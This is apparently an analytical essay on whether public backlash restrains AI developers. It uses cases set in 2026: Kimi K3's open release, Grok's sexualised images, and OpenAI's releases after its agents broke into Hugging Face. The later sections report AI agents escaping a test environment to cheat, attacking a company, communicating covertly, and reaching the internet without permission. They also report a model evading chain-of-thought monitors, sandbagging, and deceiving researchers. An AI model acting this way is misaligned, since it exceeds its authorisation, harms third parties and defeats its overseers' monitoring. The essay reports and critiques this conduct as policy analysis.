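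Event studies may be harder to do well for AI than for airlines. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that news about one AI company also moves the shares of its competitors, and of publishers and legal software companies. If a catastrophe made investors sell every AI company's shares at once, the American stock market would fall too, because these companies make up a large part of it. A comparison with the market would then understate the responsible developer's loss.

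An event study also needs a precise date. A plane crash has one, but investigators might take months to connect an epidemic to an AI model, if they ever did. Investors would adjust their estimates with each rumour and denial, so a two-day window would miss most of the loss. A private company has no public share price to study, so outsiders who wanted to know what backlash cost OpenAI in 2026 had to look at its revenue.

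The greatest difficulty in applying these cases to AI is scale. The 1979 crash killed 273 people, and nobody can estimate from a 2% loss after a plane crash how much a developer would lose after a million deaths, though the loss couldn't exceed the developer's value. Bhopal is probably the closest case, because it killed thousands of people who were not Union Carbide's customers. The company paid $470 million to settle India's claims in 1989 and remained independent until Dow Chemical bought it in 2001.

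## Developers that face little pressure, and rivals' releases

Event studies estimate what an average company loses after a disaster. When nobody can undo a release, that average matters less than the developer with the least to lose or the most faith in its own model. Once that developer has published a dangerous model's weights, the other developers' caution prevents much less harm.

### The unilateralist's curse

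*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, without needing the others' consent. It uses the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

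When several people can each take an action without the others' agreement, each estimates whether it will do more good than harm, and some estimates will be too high. If the action is in fact harmful, one person with a high enough estimate will still go ahead, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that someone's estimate is that high. This can happen even if they all care only about the common good. AI developers also want to make money, which makes a harmful release more likely.

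Suppose that each of N developers independently has a probability q of holding back. The chance that at least one of them releases is

**1 − q^N**

If ten developers each independently have a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The table gives other examples, also with invented figures.

| Ten developers that could each release a similar dangerous model | Chance that at least one does |
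| --- | --- |
| Each has a 90% chance of holding back | 65% |
| Each has a 99% chance of holding back | 10% |
| Nine have a 99% chance of holding back, one has a 50% chance | 54% |
| Each has a 90% chance of holding back, but all ten always decide alike | 10% |

If public pressure made each of ten developers ten times less likely to release, the chance that at least one releases would fall from 65% to about 10%. But if one developer ignores the pressure and has a 50% chance of releasing, the overall chance is 54%, and it would still be 50% if the other nine never released.

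The formula assumes that developers decide independently, but they read the same research, hire one another's staff and often run similar tests. If all ten always reached the same decision, the chance of a release would be 10%, the same as for a single developer. If they followed a shared judgement half the time and decided separately the other half, it would be about 38%.

Agreement among developers is less helpful when they all mistakenly believe a capability is harmless, because they will all release it. Competition also links their decisions, since one company's release gives the others a reason to hurry. This makes later releases more likely but does not prevent the first.

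Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should be more reluctant to act when more others could have acted instead. In one of their examples, someone deciding alone should act if the estimated benefit is above zero, but if there are four such people, each should act only if their estimate exceeds zero by about the size of a typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who adjust in this way largely escape the problem. The group could also pool its information, vote, or leave the decision to an existing institution such as a law. But national laws may only shift the problem to the level of countries, since the country that views the action most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

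Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that people who defied their peers have often been right, which counts against their own advice. Most officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought it would do harm, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. The objection has some force for AI, because a company that sells access to its best model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private. Its refusal to publish them is therefore only weak evidence that publishing would be dangerous.

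### Which developers have little to lose

Public pressure can reach some developers much more easily than others.

| Developer | What backlash could cost it | What protects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Subscribers, business customers, staff and investors | The number of people who already rely on ChatGPT |
| Meta | Programmers' goodwill and its standing in Washington | Its income from other products |
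| Moonshot | Overseas subscribers and foreign investors | Support at home, and users who run its models without paying it |
| xAI | Subscribers, and advertisers on its social network, X | Elon Musk, an owner who can ignore critics |

A small, little-known developer may be less exposed to public backlash than any of these. Runway, for example, published the version of Stable Diffusion that its better-known partner was holding back.

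### Kimi K3 and criticism from abroad

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only as a hosted model. It planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave critics eleven days to persuade it not to. In Moonshot's tests, the model generally did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and worse than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

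Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopian hellscape. He also said that K3 seemed to be a very good model. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling American models, meaning training its own model on their answers. According to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed*, the White House was also reportedly considering putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List. Americans would then need a licence to access their models.

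The most specific criticism came on 23 July from two government bodies that test AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to write software exploits or carry out cyberattacks. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so in an average of 20 cases.

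The testers found weak safeguards on a model that was well behind the most dangerous ones. A developer could read that as a warning or as permission to release the model. Moonshot published the weights on Monday 27 July, along with tools for running the model efficiently (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

Demand was so high that Moonshot ran out of computing power and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3. The model took first place on a public leaderboard for building web pages, and the programmer Simon Willison called it "excellent" when he linked to the weights (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). According to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, the launch added to a fall in American technology shares, and the Nasdaq index lost 1.4% that Friday.

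Criticism from abroad may do little harm to a Chinese developer. Moonshot, unlike Meta, had little goodwill to lose among American politicians. Many of the loudest critics worked for competitors or wanted to restrict Chinese technology, so users could attribute their complaints to self-interest. One observer quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) took the American companies' lobbying against open weights as a sign that they were "clearly worried". People who download the weights can also keep using them even if they come to distrust Moonshot.

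Customers might still have a reason to distrust the model. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that organisations should be careful with models whose origins they can't fully examine, because the models might contain something harmful or send data back to the developer. This is a reputational weakness for Chinese models, but it concerns the customer's safety rather than the safety of people whom someone might use the model to attack.

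Moonshot showed more restraint with its next release. In October 2026 it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, again as a hosted model, with the weights to follow by 4 November. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from parts of the training. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions.

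Leaving out training data is harder for users to reverse than a filter, so the omission was a real safeguard, although the model kept about nine-tenths of its score. Moonshot may have been responding to the July tests or the threat of American restrictions. It was also preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, after a private funding round that valued it at about $50 billion. If the listing made Moonshot more careful, foreign opinion may matter more to Chinese developers as they grow. The valuation suggests that the summer's criticism had not deterred investors.

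### Why openness earns a good name

Chinese open-weight developers deserve some of the admiration they receive. Hugging Face had to use one of their models to investigate the attack on its systems, after American models refused some of the work. The safeguards behind those refusals may well have stopped some criminals, but they also hindered Hugging Face's investigation.

Security researchers have a similar complaint. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting it. Those academics can use an open model without asking. Ordinary users seem to like the Chinese models too. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

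Releasing the weights also suits a company with too few chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Krywko that doing so lets a developer use computing power that other companies have already paid for. Moonshot couldn't serve everyone who wanted to use K3, but cloud companies could host it, and Moonshot could still sell its own subscriptions.

In the condition for holding back, G is the profit from releasing and R is the reputational penalty for caution. Both are probably large for Moonshot, since people admire it for giving its models away. The penalty for causing harm is smaller, because its foreign critics have little they can withhold from it and investigators would struggle to trace an attack to a downloaded model. A company in that position that cares about its reputation can release more than one that doesn't care.

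Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restraint by American companies would achieve much, because people with bad intentions could get comparable models elsewhere. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems in a few companies' hands. His first point is the unilateralist's curse from the cautious developers' side. That argument holds only if someone else will soon release an equally capable model. In July, K3 was still well behind the best American models at hacking, so their developers' restraint was giving defenders more time.

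### What Beijing has said and done

Unlike foreign critics, the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. Webster (2026) notes this power in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* and concludes that the government evidently didn't consider Kimi K3 or its predecessors an unacceptable risk.

In Shanghai on 17 July, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for "security and controllability" and better measures against loss of control. Some people took the call for openness as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Webster disagrees because Xi also called for control. He thinks Beijing wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

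He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the best models need expensive hardware to run at full capacity and anyone who used one to reach many Chinese citizens would have to use heavily monitored platforms. He finds it more plausible that Beijing would act over cyberattacks on Chinese interests. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher quoted by Shen (2026), similarly expects that China may come to find models with the hacking and biological abilities of Anthropic's Mythos too dangerous to release, especially openly.

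Before K3 came out, Chinese officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced models and punishing the theft of AI technology more severely, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The main aims were to protect national security and keep control of valuable technology. Restricting foreign access could prevent an open release, but an official worried about losing an advantage might still allow the release of a dangerous model that competitors already had.

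### Grok's sexualised images

xAI should have been easier than Moonshot to embarrass. It is an American company, it sells to Americans, and its chatbot Grok posts many of its answers on X for everyone to see. In late December 2025 users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or less, and Grok published the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children.

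Musk at first treated the trend as a joke, replying to some of the pictures with laughing emojis. He later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and accused British ministers of wanting an excuse for censorship. Journalists who wrote to xAI received an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". On 6 January, during the outcry, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion.

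| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9 January | X let only paying subscribers request images from Grok in public replies |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation, and X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes |
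| 26 January | The European Commission opened an investigation |
| 2 December | An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply |

The first restriction was weak because subscribers could still edit pictures, and other users could do so elsewhere in the service. The second covered everyone, but in the following weeks Reuters journalists found that Grok still sometimes made sexualised pictures of people after being told that those people had not consented.

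Government action seems to have been the more immediate cause of the changes. For about a week, xAI faced worldwide disgust and did little. The broader restriction came within days of two national blocks and a British investigation that could have ended in a large fine. X also said it would prevent users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis in places where that was illegal, which suggests it was worried about the law. But the governments were responding partly to public anger, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

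The outcry met almost all the conditions that normally make reputation an effective check. The harm was visible and clearly caused by Grok, the victims could speak for themselves, and xAI could change the model for all users at once. But staff and outside investors couldn't easily overrule Musk, and some of his supporters probably liked him better for defying his critics. L can be small for such an owner even when the harm is widely known.

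The EU then banned such images by amending its AI Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the amendment came into force in July 2026 and also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect almost a year after the scandal began, too late for the first victims, but it applies to a developer whether or not the owner minds criticism. European authorities will find it easier to enforce against a hosted service like Grok than against someone running a downloaded model at home.

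### When a rival releases first

A careless release can also weaken the rules that more careful developers set for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The full version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals with risks of severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in the area concerned only if it:

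- rigorously confirms that the other developer has released such a system
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

Developers have a reasonable argument for loosening safeguards when a rival releases a model without them. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, a strict filter on ChatGPT prevents few attacks but still inconveniences biologists. OpenAI's customers might also leave for the less careful company, which would then have more influence.

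Critics of OpenAI's updated safety framework thought it would start a race to the bottom. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Gary Marcus said that OpenAI was signalling that none of its promises about safety were "carved in stone", and that competition governed its decisions. Others praised the company for publishing the framework at all and for making its risk categories clearer.

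OpenAI wrote the last condition to prevent such a race, but the condition ties its safeguards to those of the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 30%, and they would still be "more protective". Only the second condition would rule out that change, and OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has meaningfully increased. If several companies adopted the same policy, each could weaken its safeguards slightly and the change would seem harmless given what the others had already done.

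OpenAI's promise to acknowledge a change publicly gives critics something specific to object to. It also lets OpenAI answer that another company went first, which would shift some of the blame to a developer that may not care about it.

Kimi K3 would have been a hard case to judge under this policy. Its safeguards were plainly weaker than OpenAI's, but OpenAI would also have had to confirm that the model could, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. K3 had only occasionally broken into a weakly defended target.

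Chinese developers have also begun to judge their models against what is already available. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, which had received an F in that summer's AI Safety Index, published a risk policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek sorts models into three levels in each area.

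| Level | How the new model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety tests |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but behind the best hosted ones | Further risk analysis, strict precautions and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the best hosted models | Committee approval, and evidence of a wide margin below its limit for acceptable risk |

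Before DeepSeek opens any model, it will test it without the filters that protect its hosted service. This is a sensible precaution, because an attacker would use the model without those filters. The company's committee has at least seven members, but they come from its management and teams, and outside experts are invited only when necessary.

A rival's release can change these levels even if DeepSeek does nothing. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that needed committee approval one month may need only the usual tests the next. Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier of cyber capability has the same weakness, because other developers can move that frontier.

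By September 2026, OpenAI had not loosened its requirements for its most dangerous model. In *Path to Astra*, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. But in August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after one of its models broke into another company's systems.

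## OpenAI's releases after its models broke into other companies in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. By the end of September it had paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release. But it had also released GPT-6 Astra, which was better at hacking than any model it had sold before and harder to monitor than its predecessor.

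The months after the break-ins are probably the best recent test of whether reputation restrains a developer when the danger is grave. People knew the models were OpenAI's, members of Congress were demanding answers, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI said that its models were responsible |
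| 10 August | 29 members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for its records |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups published reports on the break-in |
| 3 September | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 9–10 September | Two senators wrote to OpenAI about Astra |
| 20 September | An AI agent got onto the live internet during training, and OpenAI began to halt work on its strongest models |
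| 28 September | OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | The second pause ended |
| November | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it suspected an autonomous AI agent but didn't know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until a week after the breach. It found the evidence on 20 July and disclosed it the following day.

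The models had been taking a very hard hacking test without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products. They escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face in an effort to cheat on the test. OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The non-profits found that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) had been exchanging messages without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also used accounts on four other services.

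The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected. Still, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning anyone gets.

OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting its role quickly once it knew. But it had strong reasons to do so, because Hugging Face was already investigating and might have traced the attack, and hacking a company is a felony when a person does it. Its disclosure is therefore weak evidence that it would reveal a danger nobody else had noticed. In late May, some of its staff had already seen an agent get onto the internet without permission, and the public did not learn of this until after the break-in.

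### The August pause and the release of Astra

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff who receive an alert about a model's behaviour must now stop the training run or test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

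eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold after the two weeks ended. Anthropic, its main rival, did not join the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. The article adds that neither company was stopping.

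Sixteen days after announcing the pause, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and suggested that people might one day see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got the model first so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. This was a hosted release, so OpenAI could still withdraw the model.

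The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for hacking ability because the model, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers monitor such models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

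OpenAI argued in its defence that Astra was less likely to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, a model that wrote less incriminating text would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI had other evidence, including tests of whether Astra stayed within its permissions, and had extended its monitoring to all customers' use of Astra with tools.

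On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to say that an absence of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable in every setting. It also expanded the description of the tests' limitations. Researchers had been criticising the release, and the revision may have been a response. If so, the criticism led OpenAI to describe the risk more carefully but did not change who could use the model.

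### What critics asked for and what they got

In July, executives at other AI companies asked OpenAI how the break-in had happened. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and Brockman avoided journalists' questions (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to disclose more (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026)). Members of Congress made similar requests in August and September.

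| Who asked | What they wanted | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delangue | The details of the attack, and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence | Admitted Hugging Face to a programme for defenders and published a 37-page report |
| Casar and 28 other House members | The logs, and answers to 23 questions by 24 August | Replied on 31 August without releasing the logs |
| Senator Blumenthal | Answers to seven questions, and a law requiring independent audits | Called for mandatory federal safety rules on the day of the letter |
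| Senator Van Hollen | Proof that Astra could be monitored well enough, or its withdrawal | Kept selling Astra |

In their August letter, Casar (2026) and the other House members asked when OpenAI had learned of the attack, whether anyone had been monitoring the agents, and how often its models had overstepped their limits in the past year. OpenAI replied mostly by pointing to material it had already published. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called this "insufficient" and said OpenAI had not disclosed how many times its models had accessed the internet without permission, how it had classified the models under its own safety framework, or whether it had told law enforcement.

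Casar also objected to the limits on the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research had read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, so they couldn't properly examine how the agents had begun to communicate in May or what the agents did inside OpenAI's own network after 13 July. METR thanked OpenAI and called its cooperation an excellent precedent. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

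Outside researchers soon discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to communicate for weeks, which OpenAI's account had left out. Blumenthal (2026), who had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak in 2023, cited the discovery in his letter to Sam Altman. He wrote that the researchers believed OpenAI had known about the site by June and had cut off access. If so, OpenAI had not disclosed the site for more than two months, even when it published what looked like a full account.

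Blumenthal also asked why OpenAI had released a less monitorable model weeks after its agents were caught evading safeguards. His evidence of Astra's weaknesses included a post by Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn. The next day Senator Chris Van Hollen gave OpenAI until 17 September to say what standard Astra had met and whether federal agencies had tested it. According to TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, he said OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models if it could not show that they were monitorable enough. On 29 September OpenAI added Dots, always-on personal agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card.

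The letters had no legal force, and the signatories, all Democrats and then the minority in both houses of Congress, could not issue subpoenas on their own. OpenAI still told them more than it would have if it had nothing to fear from them. But it decided which records to share and with whom, and it gave critics the least when they asked for raw evidence.

### The second pause and the shelved model

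On 20 September an agent in training got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe, which assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the training run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI dated the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October.

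The public learned of the pause on 25 September, the same day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites that summer. In one case, agents had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision to halt training came hours after the disclosure. OpenAI attributed the pause to the gap in its network controls, which it would have needed to fix anyway. But embarrassment over the federal websites could have made the pause broader or hastened its announcement.

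OpenAI kept releasing products during the pause. It launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, around 22 September, and Dots a week later. Customers could still use Astra, although OpenAI had restricted its own staff's work with its strongest models.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October (The Irish Times, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*), but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company said the model fell short "in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model also tried to deceive researchers. People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar,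 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's findings that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was better at evading monitors in some tests.

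### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests. This is believable because the fault it described was specific and resembled what had gone wrong at Hugging Face. The company had also introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely. But a test only blocks a release if the company has decided what score is too low and is willing to stick to that decision. The test failure does not explain why OpenAI set a standard the model could not meet.

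Fear of a backlash could have influenced that choice. The decision came three days after the news about federal websites, and Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development. If OpenAI had then released a model it knew exceeded its permissions, and the model had broken into something, the company would have looked reckless and hypocritical. These circumstances made L larger in the earlier condition for holding back. OpenAI could also have easily foreseen the embarrassment of another break-in, so p was not a remote guess.

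The release of Astra counts against this explanation. OpenAI began selling it the day after Casar's second letter, when the break-in was still in the news, while admitting that the model was harder to monitor. Public anger was probably no weaker on 3 September than on 28 September. OpenAI may have acted differently because it stood to gain much more from Astra, its new flagship, which it said surpassed Anthropic's best models. By the end of September, withholding GPT-6.1 meant giving up only the extra sales from an improved version, and OpenAI had a replacement ready by November.

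OpenAI may also have been trying to influence legislation. On the day Blumenthal wrote his letter, the company's chief global affairs officer published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which called for mandatory national safety rules. It also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, young people's use of chatbots, and screening by companies that make DNA. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and said the recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind. A company that wants lawmakers to trust its advice has good reason not to release a model that fails its own tests, but this reason, too, applied to Astra.

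Federal officials had more immediate power over releases. Government review of new models under Executive Order 14409 was voluntary, but officials could restrict models without a new law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The restrictions were fully lifted only after 18 days of private negotiations, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration.

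Officials could therefore have discouraged the release of GPT-6.1 Astra without the public hearing about it, but little suggests that they did. OpenAI attributed the decision to its own standards, and days earlier President Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Commercial incentives could explain OpenAI's release decisions without any outside pressure. Businesses buy agents to work unsupervised in their email, files and databases, and an agent that ignores its permissions could delete a customer's records or share confidential ones. OpenAI knew that buyers cared about this, and advertised in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the model had produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test of difficult business tasks. A more capable but less obedient successor would have been hard to sell to the same customers.

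These explanations predict different things about OpenAI's records and its later conduct.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's own tests | A pass mark that it set before it saw GPT-6.1 Astra's results, and has since applied to other models |
| Backlash | Internal messages about the press or the share sale, or the release of a model with similar faults before July |
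| Fear of legislation | Advice from its policy staff to wait, or weaker standards once the threat of new laws recedes |
| Government review | An objection from officials, dated before 28 September |
| Commercial need | Complaints from businesses that tried the model, or forecasts of poor sales |

Outsiders have almost none of this evidence. Because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, it did not have to publish the report that California's SB 53 requires for a new model. If it published that model's test scores beside those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders could at least see whether it had applied the same standard to all three.

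According to what OpenAI has published, GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was in some respects harder still, but OpenAI released both. It withheld the model that strayed outside its instructions. Customers would notice an agent that exceeded its permissions, but most would never notice that OpenAI found its reasoning harder to check. This pattern suggests that OpenAI's decisions were driven more by test results and commercial need than by a general fear of disaster. Backlash may still have had an earlier, indirect effect by helping to persuade OpenAI to adopt stricter tests after July.

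### Whether customers punished OpenAI

The investigation itself cost OpenAI little. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, puts the cost of the computing power at $4 million to $15 million and notes that OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. The pauses and extra monitoring probably cost far more, but all of this was spending on investigation and precautions rather than a reputational penalty.

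Revenue figures give some reason to think that customers reacted. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. (Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.) OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The $50 billion figure is not comparable with the $70 billion that many outlets reported in September, because that number had been adjusted upwards to count sales through partners in full, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

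The timing does not fit a boycott over Hugging Face well. OpenAI took in about $10 billion between July and September, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That is an average rate of $40 billion a year. If the two figures count revenue in the same way, OpenAI was still growing quickly while the break-in was most in the news, and growth stopped afterwards. Businesses on long contracts could have taken until autumn to leave, but monthly ChatGPT subscribers could have left in July.

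Flat revenue has other possible causes. Competitors were releasing new models, and some customers may have been cutting their AI spending. OpenAI's caution could also have contributed, because it left the company without GPT-6.1 Astra to sell in October. In that case, the stagnation would partly be a result of OpenAI's restraint rather than a punishment for recklessness.

Identifying a reputational penalty would require knowing whether cancellations jumped after 21 July or 25 September, what reasons departing customers gave, and where they went. Even then, customers who wanted a developer without such incidents had few good options, because Anthropic had found three cases of its own models getting into outside systems during tests and Meta had disclosed a similar incident.

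Investors may have had more influence than customers. Forlini expected the handling of the break-in to affect OpenAI's share price when the company went public, and therefore the wealth of executives and employees who owned shares. That gave the people making release decisions a personal reason to care about the company's reputation and to control what was said about the break-in. A former employee told Forlini that friends still at OpenAI had stopped talking about the incident.

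### Did the pressure work?

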